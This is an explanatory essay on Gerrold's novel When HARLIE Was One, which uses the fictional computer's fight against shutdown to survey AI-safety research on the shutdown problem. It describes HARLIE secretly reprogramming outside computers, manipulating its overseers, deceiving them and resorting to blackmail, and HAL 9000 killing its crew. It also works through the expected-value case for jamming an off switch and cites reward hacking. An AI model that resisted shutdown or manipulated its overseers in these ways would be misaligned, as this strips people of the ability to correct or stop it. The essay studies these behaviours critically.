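# HARLIE's Fight Against Shutdown in David Gerrold's When HARLIE Was One

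## The novel, its characters and its two versions

*When HARLIE Was One* is a 1972 science fiction novel by the American writer David Gerrold about a thinking computer that tries to avoid being shut down. Gerrold published a rewritten version in 1988 as *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One (Release 2.0)*. The company that owns the computer, HARLIE, has spent heavily on it without making a profit, and the board of directors wants to turn it off and sell the parts. Most of the book is conversation, chiefly between HARLIE and David Auberson, the psychologist who runs the project. To survive, HARLIE gets into computers outside the company, meddles in the lives of the people it depends on, and finally designs a machine so grand that the board has trouble rejecting it.

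In the novel, Gerrold asked how a capable machine would behave if it learned that its owners meant to turn it off. AI safety researchers, who work to keep AI systems from doing harm, now ask the same question about real systems.

### How the book came about

Gerrold, born Jerrold David Friedman, grew up in Southern California and earned a degree in theatre arts there. His first sales were television scripts, including "The Trouble with Tribbles" (1967), a well-known episode of *Star Trek*. He was 25 when the first HARLIE story appeared and 28 when the novel did. SF Encyclopedia's *Gerrold, David* calls the novel perhaps his best-known work.

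HARLIE first appeared in the magazine *Galaxy*. Telltale Books' catalogue entry *Oracle for a White Rabbit* dates the first story, "Oracle for a White Rabbit", to December 1969. Its entries for the other three, *The God Machine*, *Trouble with G.O.D* and *For G.O.D.’s Sake*, date them to May 1970, May-June 1972 and July-August 1972. The last two came out so close to the book that they were probably pieces of a finished manuscript. Science fiction readers call a novel like this, assembled from stories already published in magazines, a fix-up. The stories fit together better than one might expect. A blog review, *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), finds that "Oracle for a White Rabbit" reads like a fragment of a novel even on its own, since it opens an argument about art and reason and then stops.

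The first edition was a book-club hardcover. Author Wars' *When Harlie Was One*, a collectors' catalogue entry, identifies it as the Nelson Doubleday printing, 247 pages at $1.49. Ballantine's paperback followed, and the entry copies the dates from the paperback's copyright page, July 1972 for the book-club edition and October for the paperback. The novel was nominated for both of science fiction's main awards. SFWA's *When Harlie Was One*, a page from the writers' association that gives the Nebula Awards, records a 1972 nomination for Best Novel. The Hugo Awards' *1973 Hugo Awards* lists the book among six nominees, along with two novels by Robert Silverberg and one each by Poul Anderson, Clifford Simak and Isaac Asimov, whose *The Gods Themselves* won.

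Self-aware computers were already a stock subject by then. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* groups HARLIE with Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), and with the telephone network that comes alive in Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964). Many readers think first of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 2019 blog review rejects the comparison because HARLIE is a riddling character who writes verse. Eden (2022), in *Book Review*, places the novel in the shadow of *2001* but finds it much more grounded in its own present.

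Bantam published the 1988 rewrite, which updated the technology and reworked much of the dialogue. BenBella Books reissued that text in January 2014, so recent copies contain the second version. HARLIE's full name is a fair first clue to which version a summary follows. In 1972 HARLIE stood for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents; in the rewrite it stands for Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine. Novotny (2019), in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, a library reference article with the fullest published plot summary, uses the 1972 name. Eden's *Book Review* covers the rewrite, Release 2.0, and he came away wanting to read the original. A longer and more hostile essay, also titled *Book Review*, covers the same version.

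### The people around HARLIE

The novel is set in the late twentieth century at a company called Human Analogue Computers. Seven characters matter to whether HARLIE stays on.

| Character | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| HARLIE | The company's experimental computer | To keep running, and to make sense of human beings |
| David Auberson | Research psychologist, head of the project, HARLIE's teacher | To understand HARLIE and to save it |
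| Don Handley | Design engineer, Auberson's colleague | To find out why the machine behaves oddly and whether it is under control |
| Carl Elzer | Newest member of the board | To close the project and recover the money |
| Dorne | Chairman of the board | To stop a very large expense |
| Annie Stimson | Dorne's executive secretary | Her love affair with Auberson, which HARLIE helps along |
| Stanley Kroft (Novotny's spelling) | Research scientist whose "hyper-state" process made HARLIE possible | His invention, and the large shareholding he has kept quiet about |

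Auberson is hard to place in this list because he is supposed to judge HARLIE but is also attached to it. The hostile *Book Review* describes the two as something like father and son. Annie Stimson works for the man who wants HARLIE gone and falls in love with the man who wants to keep it. Eden complains that Gerrold made almost nothing of this promising situation, and that Annie hardly does anything except swoon.

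The portrayal of Elzer is the more serious weakness. According to the hostile critic, Gerrold makes him a cheap villain, conniving and pathetic, who suspects HARLIE for the wrong reasons even though his suspicion is "more than warranted". Because the machine's one determined opponent cares about money, the board hears the case for caution as a complaint about cost, and nobody with better motives presses it. The critic was judging Release 2.0, but in Novotny's account of the first version Elzer is also greedy, and the dispute begins with the expense.

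### The plot

In Novotny's account, HARLIE keeps "tripping out" into strange poetry, and Auberson and Handley try to learn why. Auberson discovers that HARLIE is trying to understand the irrational human race. HARLIE then asks him what the purpose of human existence is, and he has no answer.

Meanwhile Elzer and Dorne are growing nervous about the money. Elzer suggests shutting HARLIE down and selling the parts to recover some of the stockholders' investment. They tell Auberson to prove that HARLIE can make a profit, though both have already made up their minds. Auberson tells HARLIE that it has to earn its keep.

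Auberson finds that HARLIE has been using its telephone line to connect to computers outside the company and reprogram them. It has also been corresponding secretly with Kroft and matchmaking between Auberson and Annie. The matchmaking is so obvious that Novotny takes it as a sign that HARLIE wants Auberson to know what it is up to. Auberson and Handley begin to fear that the machine is out of control. According to both reviewers of Release 2.0, HARLIE also resorts to blackmail in that version, which angers Auberson.

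HARLIE has taken the demand for profit seriously and has had 180,000 feet of specifications, about 34 miles, printed for a G.O.D., or Graphic Omniscient Device. The machine would give HARLIE access to all knowledge and let it solve every problem put to it. The paper's arrival throws the company and its branches across the country into an uproar.

Auberson goes into the board meeting sure that HARLIE will be shut down. Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies the directors into accepting the proposal. Auberson learns afterwards that the G.O.D. will not be quite the salvation for humanity he had pictured, and will be useful chiefly to HARLIE, who has been manipulating events all along. He reflects that human beings may need to find a "new game".

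The hostile *Book Review* describes the ending of Release 2.0 somewhat differently, treating the meeting as Auberson's triumph, won with a rapturous speech about what the G.O.D. will do for the world. HARLIE sees that the new machine will leave it as remote from Auberson and the others as God is from mankind, and dislikes the prospect. Auberson, who was deeply depressed a few pages earlier at the thought of HARLIE's death, shrugs at a separation almost as complete.

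### How HARLIE works and how it learns

In the story, HARLIE is the first self-aware computer and the first that programs itself. An ordinary computer of 1972 followed a programmer's instructions, and if the result was wrong, the programmer changed them. HARLIE has "judgment circuits", hardware invented by Gerrold that lets it write and revise its own instructions. Kroft's hyper-state process, a fictional piece of physics, makes such a mind possible. Neither corresponds to any real technology. The plot needs only their effect, which is that Handley can know exactly how he built HARLIE and still be unable to predict what HARLIE will do next.

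Nobody can correct HARLIE by reading through its program, so the psychologist Auberson talks to it by typing, and HARLIE types back. In "Oracle for a White Rabbit" (1969), he asks what the problem is, and HARLIE answers in rhyme, with lines about circles that come back to their start. It is distorting its own senses on purpose, much as a person might take a drug, in the hope of reaching art without going through reason. This maddens Auberson, because HARLIE was designed to be rational. In *Foundational Cyberpunk*, a review of Release 2.0, the computer scientist Walters (2005) finds the book still fresh, and gives as an example an exchange in which one of the scientists tells HARLIE that it is supposed to think and HARLIE retorts, "What are you supposed to do?"

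Auberson teaches HARLIE much as a parent raises a child. SFWA describes him as the man responsible for guiding HARLIE from childhood into adulthood, and the novel's title gives HARLIE's age. HARLIE knows far more than Auberson but has almost no experience of life. Worlds Without End's *When Harlie Was One*, a synopsis that uses the 1972 title, credits HARLIE with infinite knowledge but no wisdom, and with ethics but, as HARLIE itself admits, no morals. In the same synopsis, HARLIE also helps Auberson learn how to love.

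Someone who has used a chatbot will recognise the typed exchange, the machine's enormous reading, and the builders who understand its parts but not its behaviour. HARLIE learns differently, though. Developers shape a present-day language model mainly through training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and the finished model does not normally rewrite itself while it talks. HARLIE's training and use are not separate, so every conversation with Auberson may change it, and HARLIE has a say in how.

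Readers can also learn only so much about machines from HARLIE because, as the hostile critic bluntly puts it, characters are only as smart as their authors. HARLIE claims to have read practically everything, yet on love it can offer only a handful of dictionary definitions from the 1950s. The 2019 blog reviewer likewise suspects that some of HARLIE's logical conclusions are really Gerrold's. Gerrold decided that HARLIE would fight for its life and which of its moves would work, so the book is not evidence of what a real system would do, but it can describe a course of action in enough detail for a reader to check each step against real systems.

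### Four terms

In HARLIE's case, shutdown means switching the machine off for good and selling the parts. A computer that is off for the night, or while Handley repairs it, can be started again, but HARLIE could not be restarted once the company had sold its parts. The word "shutdown" does not imply that the act would be right or wrong. BookWyrm's *When Harlie was one*, a synopsis on a site for readers, describes the novel's dilemma. If HARLIE is conscious, disconnecting it is murder, and keeping it at work for the company amounts to slavery.

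Auberson is HARLIE's overseer, the person responsible for watching the AI and correcting it, and Handley helps on the engineering side. Elzer and Dorne, on the board, can order a shutdown, but they know HARLIE mostly through reports and balance sheets. Auberson sees what HARLIE does every day but cannot decide by himself whether it is shut down. Anything that distorts his judgement is therefore likely to distort what the board hears.

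Self-preservation means acting so as to avoid being switched off or altered, whatever the motive. People tend to associate the phrase with fear of death, but a machine might also resist shutdown because it has unfinished work or because it learned the habit from human examples, and the three cases could look identical from outside. The definition includes alteration because a computer that let its owners turn it off but secretly undid their corrections would still be preserving its present aims.

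An instrumental goal is something wanted because it helps to achieve something else. Most people want money in this way. HARLIE has no use for profit itself, but pursues it because the board has made profit a condition of keeping HARLIE on. Instrumental goals can be hard to spot from outside because one act may serve several ends. When the printers turn out the plans for the G.O.D., Auberson sees a gift to humanity and the directors see a business proposal, but the plans are also a very good reason not to switch HARLIE off.

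## Why the company wants to shut HARLIE down

### The trips

HARLIE's troubles with its owners begin with what looks like a fault. In "Oracle for a White Rabbit", where HARLIE's spells of verse first appear, Auberson sits down at the keyboard knowing only that the trouble is the "same thing but worse". HARLIE's reply includes a line about rays of life that turn corners without bending. According to a 2019 blog review, the poetry is not great but is intriguing for an AI. An engineer would see the verse as a symptom of a fault, since an ordinary computer that prints nonsense has a bad part or a bad program.

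HARLIE has a sensible reason for distorting its own senses, as a drug might. Reading about the unreasonable things people do doesn't teach it what they are like from the inside. Everything HARLIE knows of the world arrives through its inputs, so scrambling them gives its reasoning something quite different to work on, and the result is the verse. In the 1972 text, HARLIE may also be copying the drug use of the people it wants to understand. According to *Books* (2014), a blog review, Gerrold assumed in that version that marijuana would become legal, and apparently removed the references to it in 1988.

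Auberson can investigate only by asking, and the weakness of the method is that HARLIE is the only witness to its own motives.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) compares HAL 9000 with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. Deep Blue has something like beliefs and desires about the chessboard, but it has none about its own beliefs, and it cannot notice and criticise its own habits of play. Dennett calls a system that can do this a higher-order intentional system, and he thinks only such a system could be morally responsible. HARLIE seems to qualify, because it has noticed a limit in the way it thinks and is tampering with itself to get past it. But Dennett also points out that a mind able to think about its own thoughts can deceive itself and others. Auberson therefore has better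 evidence that HARLIE has a mind, but less reason to believe what it says.

Auberson's complaint about the verse rests on the unexamined assumption that a thing with a purpose is faulty when it does something else. HARLIE accepts this assumption and applies it to him. HARLIE then asks what human beings are for, and what the purpose of the man who programs a computer is if the computer's purpose is to be rational. Auberson is too stunned to answer.

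Auberson could have replied in two ways, but either would have removed his basis for calling HARLIE's trips a malfunction. He could have said that nobody built human beings, so they have no purpose and nothing is wrong with them for lacking one. But a machine that now writes its own program might also have outgrown the purpose its builders gave it. If he had said instead that people choose their purposes, HARLIE could have asked why it may not choose verse as its own.

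The blog reviewer thought the question works better in the novel than in the story because HARLIE's independence is at stake there. Auberson set out to learn whether HARLIE was working properly, but the question leaves him showing HARLIE how a psychologist behaves when he cannot answer. He also has little to give the directors. He has no repair to report, because there was nothing to repair, and a machine's curiosity about mankind is hard to sell.

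In Release 2.0 Elzer eventually asks whether HARLIE is sane. The question is a good one, though the hostile *Book Review* complains that Gerrold leaves readers unable to tell whether to take it seriously. Dennett's test of whether someone can think for himself is whether reasons and new evidence can still change his mind, and HARLIE passes easily because it will discuss anything with anyone. But a customer would be paying for reliability, and a machine can pass Dennett's test without being reliable. Dennett quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that a machine "expected to be infallible" cannot also be intelligent. HARLIE's designers wanted a machine that thinks for itself, but the directors would have preferred a predictable one.

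### The directors' case

According to *Books*, a new group headed by Dorne has recently taken over the company. (The reviewer believed he had read the 1972 text, though he gives HARLIE its 1988 name.) These directors did not decide to build HARLIE and have no affection for it. They have acquired a very expensive machine with no product, and some of its parts would fetch a good price. A reader review on Goodreads' *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One* page describes the owners as seeing HARLIE as a drain on resources. The directors also answer to stockholders, whose money they would be spending to keep HARLIE running.

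The argument from cost is weaker than it sounds, though, even on purely financial grounds. The huge sum that alarms Dorne and Elzer is already spent however the directors vote, so it does not favour either course. The financial case depends on whether HARLIE's future earnings, less its running costs, are likely to exceed what the parts would fetch today. Nobody can estimate those earnings well, because nobody has owned a machine like this before. Selling is also irreversible. Waiting a year risks a year's running costs and the fall in the parts' value if HARLIE fails, while selling now risks losing the only machine of its kind when it would have succeeded. *Books* adds that the budget already covers some of the expense, so HARLIE does not seem about to ruin the company.

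The directors grant HARLIE a trial period, which is the sensible answer, but reviewers differ on whether the trial is genuine. According to the review in *Books*, the board gives way for a time and Auberson gets a real chance to show that HARLIE will be profitable. In Novotny's summary, the trial is only for show. If so, HARLIE could not have saved itself by honest work, however good.

HARLIE's tampering with other people's computers later gives the directors a much better reason to shut it down. The company is responsible for what its machine does to their equipment, and a director can object to the tampering without deciding whether machines think. Even Auberson and Handley, who want HARLIE to survive, fear that it is out of control. The objection to tampering ought to have carried weight in the boardroom. But one hostile critic found that hardly anyone in Release 2.0 resists the idea that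 HARLIE is sentient, or the later idea that it should be allowed to become something like a god.

### Earning its keep, murder and slavery

According to the publisher's description of the reissue on the site of its distributor, Simon & Schuster, HARLIE must prove "his existence and value". An accountant could settle HARLIE's value, but to prove its existence, in the sense that matters here, HARLIE has to show that it is someone whom a shutdown would harm.

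Auberson's official task is to show that HARLIE can earn enough to justify its cost. Elzer can accept this argument without believing anything about consciousness. But it protects HARLIE poorly, because it assumes that HARLIE deserves to run only as long as it is profitable. If HARLIE had a bad year, or if someone offered more for its parts, the same argument would justify selling it. The company pays for Auberson too, but nobody suggests that his right to live depends on whether he is profitable.

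According to *Books*, Auberson is convinced that shutting HARLIE down would amount to murder. That would be true only if HARLIE is conscious, its kind of consciousness gives it a claim to life like a human being's, and the shutdown is permanent.

The evidence that HARLIE is conscious comes mostly from conversation. Eden was reading the novel in June 2022, just as news came out that someone at Google had become convinced that the company's AI was sentient. He describes a similar plot, in which a researcher talks to his computer and gradually comes to believe it is alive. People reach this belief easily. K. J. Khan points out in Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot* (2026) that people name their robot vacuum cleaners and feel sorry for them when they get stuck in a corner. HARLIE also stands to gain a lot from Auberson's belief.

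HARLIE's trips are better evidence that it has feelings than its eloquence is. Nobody asked it for verse, and the verse makes it look defective to the people deciding whether to keep it. A machine that only wanted to appear valuable would have kept quiet. This is far from proof, since a program can do pointless things without feeling anything, but at least HARLIE was not writing the poems to argue for its own survival.

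In Release 2.0, Auberson insists that any body with a rational consciousness, carbon or silicon, is therefore a human being. The hostile critic objects that Auberson assumes a mind can exist apart from the human body, and says that for Aristotle a living being's form and matter are one, so separating them destroys it. This would be a strong objection to the idea of a mind that had no body or moved between bodies. But Auberson is talking about bodies, and HARLIE's hardware is its body. An Aristotelian could still deny that a manufactured thing has the right kind of unity, though the critic would have to argue for that separately.

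Auberson overreaches with the word "human". HARLIE does not need to belong to our species to have a claim to life, and Dennett gives a better argument for that claim. Suppose someone wrote a complete artificial life history into a machine, so that it had exactly the capabilities, dispositions and weaknesses of a real person. Dennett thinks it would have the same moral standing as that person, because its origin would make no difference to what it could do. The dispute then depends on HARLIE's capabilities. Dennett thinks a machine needs some understanding of the human condition to be a moral agent, but that "a modicum will do nicely", since plenty of people cannot imagine themselves in anyone else's place. HARLIE probably has that much. A Goodreads reader notes that it cannot feel love because it has no sense of touch, but it works hard to find out what love is.

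Whether the shutdown would end HARLIE depends on what the company does with its parts. Dennett argues that the astronaut Dave Bowman commits assault, not murder, when he disconnects HAL, because he removes the memory units intact and someone could put them back. By the same test, Elzer's plan to sell HARLIE's parts is much graver. Dennett also thinks a manufacturer could copy a finished HAL as easily as a compact disc, which suggests a compromise where the company stores HARLIE's memory and sells the machine. But HARLIE depends on its judgment circuits, so once the company had sold those, it would have a record of HARLIE and nothing to run it on.

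If Auberson is right that HARLIE is a person, then HARLIE can be blamed for tampering with other firms' computers. Society may restrain a person who does this, but it does not normally kill him, and it does not let his creditors decide his punishment. HARLIE's cost would therefore not justify shutting it down, and fear of what it might do would justify only confining it. The company could do that by cutting HARLIE's telephone line. This would remove most of the danger and leave HARLIE alive, but it would also take away one of HARLIE's ways of earning money.

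The charge of slavery, like the charge of murder, assumes that HARLIE is a person. Open Library's catalogue entry for the 1988 paperback describes the dilemma between murder and slavery, and adds that HARLIE must find a way to be both financially viable and free. Many people work for companies without being slaves, so the charge also requires that HARLIE did not agree to the work and cannot leave. A human employee who resigns loses a wage, but HARLIE would lose its electricity, its repairs and the building that houses it. Any consent it gives to work for the company is therefore given under threat of death and does not count for much.

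The remedy for HARLIE's slavery would be to free it, not to switch it off. But HARLIE could be free only if it controlled its own means of support, and that prospect alarms the hostile critic. Beneath all the talk of service, the critic writes, HARLIE wants "the power to choose what services shall be provided". A plumber has that power too, but customers who dislike the plumber's terms can call another one. There would be no other HARLIE to call, so the more people came to depend on it, the more its freedom to choose its work would give it control over them.

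Auberson can argue that HARLIE is a person and add, for anyone who doubts it, that HARLIE will also make money. This is a sound debating tactic, but the board can accept the second argument and ignore the first. HARLIE would then keep running as a profitable piece of equipment, without anyone having conceded that selling it later would be wrong.

### The demand for profit

Once the directors have asked for a profit, Auberson takes the problem to HARLIE. *Books* compares this to a father teaching his son the ways of the world. HARLIE learns that its owners may end its existence and, at the same time, what might change their minds. This gives it a motive, whatever the deeper origin of its wish to keep running. The demand for profit also lets HARLIE describe almost anything it does as an attempt to make money.

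The licence would be hard to defend. A salesman told to bring in more business knows that he may not break into a competitor's office. His manager does not say so because both take it for granted. Khan's essay describes a real case in which a machine lacked that shared understanding. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, rewarding it for points. The system learned that it could score more by repeatedly crashing into other boats than by racing. The researchers had used points as a stand-in for racing well, much as the directors use profit as a stand-in for HARLIE's worth.

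HARLIE has less excuse than the boat program, which had no information that anyone wanted a race. HARLIE can discuss at length what Auberson meant, and could ask him at the keyboard before reprogramming other people's computers. It reprograms them without asking, and Auberson has to find out for himself.

The blog reviewer, who does not identify his edition, describes the trap this creates. HARLIE has to support itself financially and does so by controlling other computers. This frightens people, so they want to shut it off. Novotny's summary leaves the order of events less certain. Auberson learns about the outside computers after the ultimatum, as one more worry, and Novotny does not say when HARLIE began using them. If HARLIE started before anyone mentioned money, it cannot claim that it was only doing as Auberson told it.

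Success cannot get HARLIE out of trouble, because the company wants to shut it down both for its cost and because the directors fear what it can do. When HARLIE proves its abilities, as the directors asked, the complaint about cost weakens but the directors become more afraid. Their fear gives HARLIE more reason to protect itself, and every protective step it takes in secret looks worse when somebody discovers it.

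HARLIE might have escaped shutdown by earning money openly, in ways the owners could inspect and stop. The plan for the G.O.D. at least goes to the board for a vote. But openness would also have required the directors to promise to keep HARLIE if it succeeded, and Dorne and Elzer, as Novotny describes them, were not going to do that. Neither side has much reason to trust the other. Eden, writing about Release 2.0, describes a computer that can reason and blackmail as the stuff of nightmares, and he says the same of the "corporate shenanigans" against it.

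### HAL under the same threat

HAL faces almost the same threat as HARLIE. In the 1968 film *2001*, HAL reports a fault in the spacecraft's antenna, and the astronauts Bowman and Frank Poole come to think the computer is mistaken. They shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL cannot hear them, to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It uses another pod to kill Poole while he is working outside, cuts off the life support of three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's modules one by one. Auberson, by contrast, tells HARLIE about the danger and asks for its help.

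In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL dreads being "deprived of all his inputs". HARLIE interferes with its own inputs out of curiosity. It can risk this because it decides when to stop, whereas a shutdown would leave it unable to decide anything.

Dennett imagines defending HAL in court. HAL may not have understood that Bowman could reverse the disconnection, and if so, its trainers are partly to blame for not explaining this. A creature that believes it is about to die has an excuse for fighting back. This is a reasonable defence of the attack on Poole, who had been planning the disconnection, but a weak defence of killing the sleeping crew, who were threatening nobody. Dennett's own example of forgivable fear is a man who lets another die to save himself, which is very different from killing three people in their sleep. Defending those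 killings requires Dennett's other suggestion, that HAL may have believed its mission mattered more than any life.

Readers disagree about why HAL kills. Khan considers it neither good nor evil. In his reading, HAL aims to complete the mission, but its orders to keep the mission's purpose secret conflict with its programming to be truthful, and once the crew are dead it no longer has to lie to them. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting on Khan's essay, cited passages in which Clarke writes of HAL's guilt and conscience, and argued that an amoral machine would have lied without any trouble. Khan replied that HAL does have some moral compass, but that it agonises about hiding the truth and has no qualms about the killing.

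Both trace HAL's breakdown to contradictory orders, and this is where HARLIE differs most. *Books* describes HARLIE as much like HAL but without the conflict and the psychotic behaviour. HARLIE has no secret mission. Its owners think it costs too much, Auberson tells it so, and it sets about solving the problem. If HAL's programmers had removed the contradiction, HAL might have kept working peacefully, and its crew might never have considered disconnecting it. It is hard to see what HARLIE's programmers could remove to stop it resisting shutdown, other than its ability to foresee a threat and plan for it.

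A Goodreads reviewer notes with approval that nobody in the novel is injured or killed, but this is not necessarily because of HARLIE's character.

HAL runs the doors and the air supply of a ship far from Earth, with five people aboard. HARLIE has a keyboard, some printers and a telephone line, in a building whose owners can cut the power. Hurting a director would only get it shut down sooner, so it has to persuade people to keep it running.

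HAL tries persuasion too, but late. It assures Bowman that it still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission", a line Dennett hears as something between sincerity and a desperate ploy. Bowman does not have to work out which it is, because HAL has already killed four people and he has every reason to disconnect it. HARLIE has given Auberson and the directors no such reason. Its arguments are self-interested but could still be sound, so Auberson and the directors have to decide on the merits whether HARLIE is a person and whether it is worth its cost.

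Arguing also leaves the board free to refuse. HARLIE does nothing wrong by pleading for its life, just as a condemned man can plead for his without defying the court. Its tampering with outside computers and its blackmail in Release 2.0 are different because they reduce the owners' power to refuse. Another Goodreads reviewer wonders whether HARLIE is capable of deception to save its life, and its secret letters to Kroft are some evidence that it is. HARLIE does these things while still talking reasonably with Auberson every day, which HAL could no longer do once it had started killing.

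## Where HARLIE's wish to keep running comes from

When Auberson warns HARLIE that the company may shut it down, HARLIE takes this as bad news. Readers hardly notice because a person would react the same way, but it isn't obvious why a machine should, however intelligent it is. Three explanations fit the novel. HARLIE's engineers may have built in the wish to keep running, HARLIE may want other things that it can get only while it is running, or it may have picked up the wish from its enormous reading. Auberson would need to know which, because an engineer could in principle remove a built-in wish, but a wish that followed from HARLIE's other aims would come back as long as HARLIE had aims.

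### A copy of a human being

HARLIE's name in the 1972 novel begins with the words "Human Analogue". In *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, Novotny describes a machine designed to mimic human thought and behaviour. Human beings want to stay alive, so if the engineers copied people thoroughly, they could have copied that wish too.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, was an early reader who doubted that it would. His files at Stanford's AI laboratory, which he directed, include a letter to Gerrold in a computer file dated 13 April 1976. In it he gives the comments he had promised on "the ideas in your book". He doesn't name the book, but he discusses HARLIE and criticises its "judgment units", so he means this novel. Only the first version existed in 1976.

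McCarthy strongly believed that human motives are closely connected with our evolution from animals, and that a programmer would have to make a deliberate effort to put them into an intelligent program. He admitted that others in the field disagreed. His reasoning was presumably that animals that did not struggle to stay alive left few descendants, so we have all inherited the struggle, but nobody has bred computers that way. He thought intellect was more universal, because it evolved to solve problems and anything else that solves problems would resemble it in many respects. A machine could therefore reason much as a person does without sharing any human motives.

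If he was right, HARLIE did not come to want to live just by becoming intelligent, so somebody at the company must have given it the wish. The novel's evidence for this is mixed. HARLIE's name suggests deliberate copying of humans, but designers who wanted a rational machine had little reason to add a fear of death.

McCarthy also found the "judgment units" implausible. He wrote that a computer's basic components matter little compared with its higher-level programming. If that were true in the story, the company could run HARLIE's program on another computer, and selling the parts would not shut HARLIE down permanently.

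The rest of the letter is advice, apart from a doubt about how HARLIE could access the telephone network. McCarthy opposed giving computers emotions that might entitle them to rights. They "should not mind being turned off", or mind anything else except harming humans. He also wrote that people should first ask such a machine what would follow from various policies about its use. The two pieces of advice are connected, because HARLIE has a stake in any question about what would happen if the company switched it off, whereas a machine that did not mind could simply answer.

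McCarthy's exception brings the problem back, though. If a machine minds only harm to humans, and works out that it can prevent some of that harm while it is running, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it an animal's attachment to life.

### Staying on as a means to something else

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012. He argued that some things help agents reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so very different agents will tend to want them, and continued existence is an obvious candidate.

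Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into steps. The first is that, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it preserves itself. It supposedly follows that agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation. Shutdown threatens self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

A machine that values only solving problems might resist being switched off, even without fear or love of life. Suppose it solves one problem a day and has ten days of work ahead of it, but there is an even chance that its owners will switch it off tonight. If it works as usual, it solves one problem today and has half a chance of solving nine more, which makes 5.5 on average. If it spends today jamming the switch, it solves nothing today but cuts the chance of shutdown to one in ten, so it can expect to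 solve nine-tenths of nine problems, or 8.1. Jamming the switch gives the higher average, so the machine does it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. Five of Thornley's six assumptions about the agent are fairly ordinary conditions of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and it must want a higher chance of whatever it prefers. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen after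 a press will try to get the button pressed, so both agents interfere with a decision that their overseers meant to keep for themselves.

The assumption about tampering is the easiest to reject. In the calculation, jamming the switch gains the machine 2.6 problems, so a dislike of defying its owners worth three problems would stop it. But with a hundred days of work ahead instead of ten, jamming the switch gains 38.6 problems, and a dislike worth three is too weak. HARLIE expects to solve a great many problems, so only a very strong dislike, or one it does not weigh against results at all, would stop it.

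Thorstad's main objection is that the argument considers one goal at a time. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on could serve some of these goals and still be the worse choice given all of them, so nobody can predict whether the agent will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much each one counts. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog with something disgusting in its mouth. The dog would like to eat it, but when its owner says to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. The dog isn't perfectly obedient, Thorstad adds, but "he will not eat me".

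A request to shut down also gives a machine information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into a mathematical model of human and machine in 2016 and 2017, in which the machine is unsure what people want and takes their attempt to stop it as a sign that it is getting something wrong. Suppose the problem-solving machine knows that its answers are sometimes faulty, and that one day of faulty answers does as much harm as ten good days do good. Once it believes there is a one in ten chance that its owners have found such a fault, another day of running is worth, on average, 0.9 minus 1, or -0.1 good days. It should then let them switch it off, even though it still cares only about solving problems.

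This reply works badly in HARLIE's case. Dorne and Elzer want to shut HARLIE down to get their money back, not because they have found a fault in its answers. HARLIE knows this, so their wish is very little evidence that its work does harm. But Auberson talks to HARLIE every day and wants it to survive, so if he concluded that it had to stop, HARLIE would have good reason to think he had seen something it had missed.

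The argument also fails if the work will go on without the machine, for example because the owners have a second computer that would do it just as well. A machine that cares only about the job then loses nothing by shutting down, but the company has no second HARLIE.

Thorstad mainly disputes a larger claim, that machines would be hard to shut down even when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The instrumental argument is much weaker there, because such a catastrophe would wreck most goals a machine might have. This is a good reason not to conclude from HARLIE's case that machines would resist shutdown even at that price. But only HARLIE's survival is at stake in the boardroom, and Thorstad expects even sceptics to accept that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

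### What training leaves open

The chess robot and the problem-solver have fixed goals, but HARLIE is still learning. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) studied machines that learn, and asked what such a machine is likely to want in situations its training did not cover. They assumed that training settles what the machine finds rewarding only in the situations it has met, and that every set of rewards that fits the training is equally likely.

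They then put the machine in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Any set of rewards that makes shutting down the best choice can be changed by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the machine can return to again and again. Training affected neither reward, so the new set is just as likely as the original, and under it a machine that gives enough weight to future rewards will carry on. The more such states there are, the more sets of rewards favour carrying on, until those that favour shutting down are a small minority.

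Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the versions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because albino snakes never came up. Present-day models also apply lessons to new cases, though imperfectly. HARLIE does too. It can discuss the reasons for a rule and does not need a separate lesson for each new case.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) also tried to remove the preference for a longer run directly, by training simple agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay the end of the game. In Thorstad's example, there are two coins, and the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary trained agent presses it, because five moves are enough to collect both coins. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained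 choose between the short and long games at random, and collect as much as they can in either. The researchers measure this neutrality in bits. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always picks the longer game scores 0.

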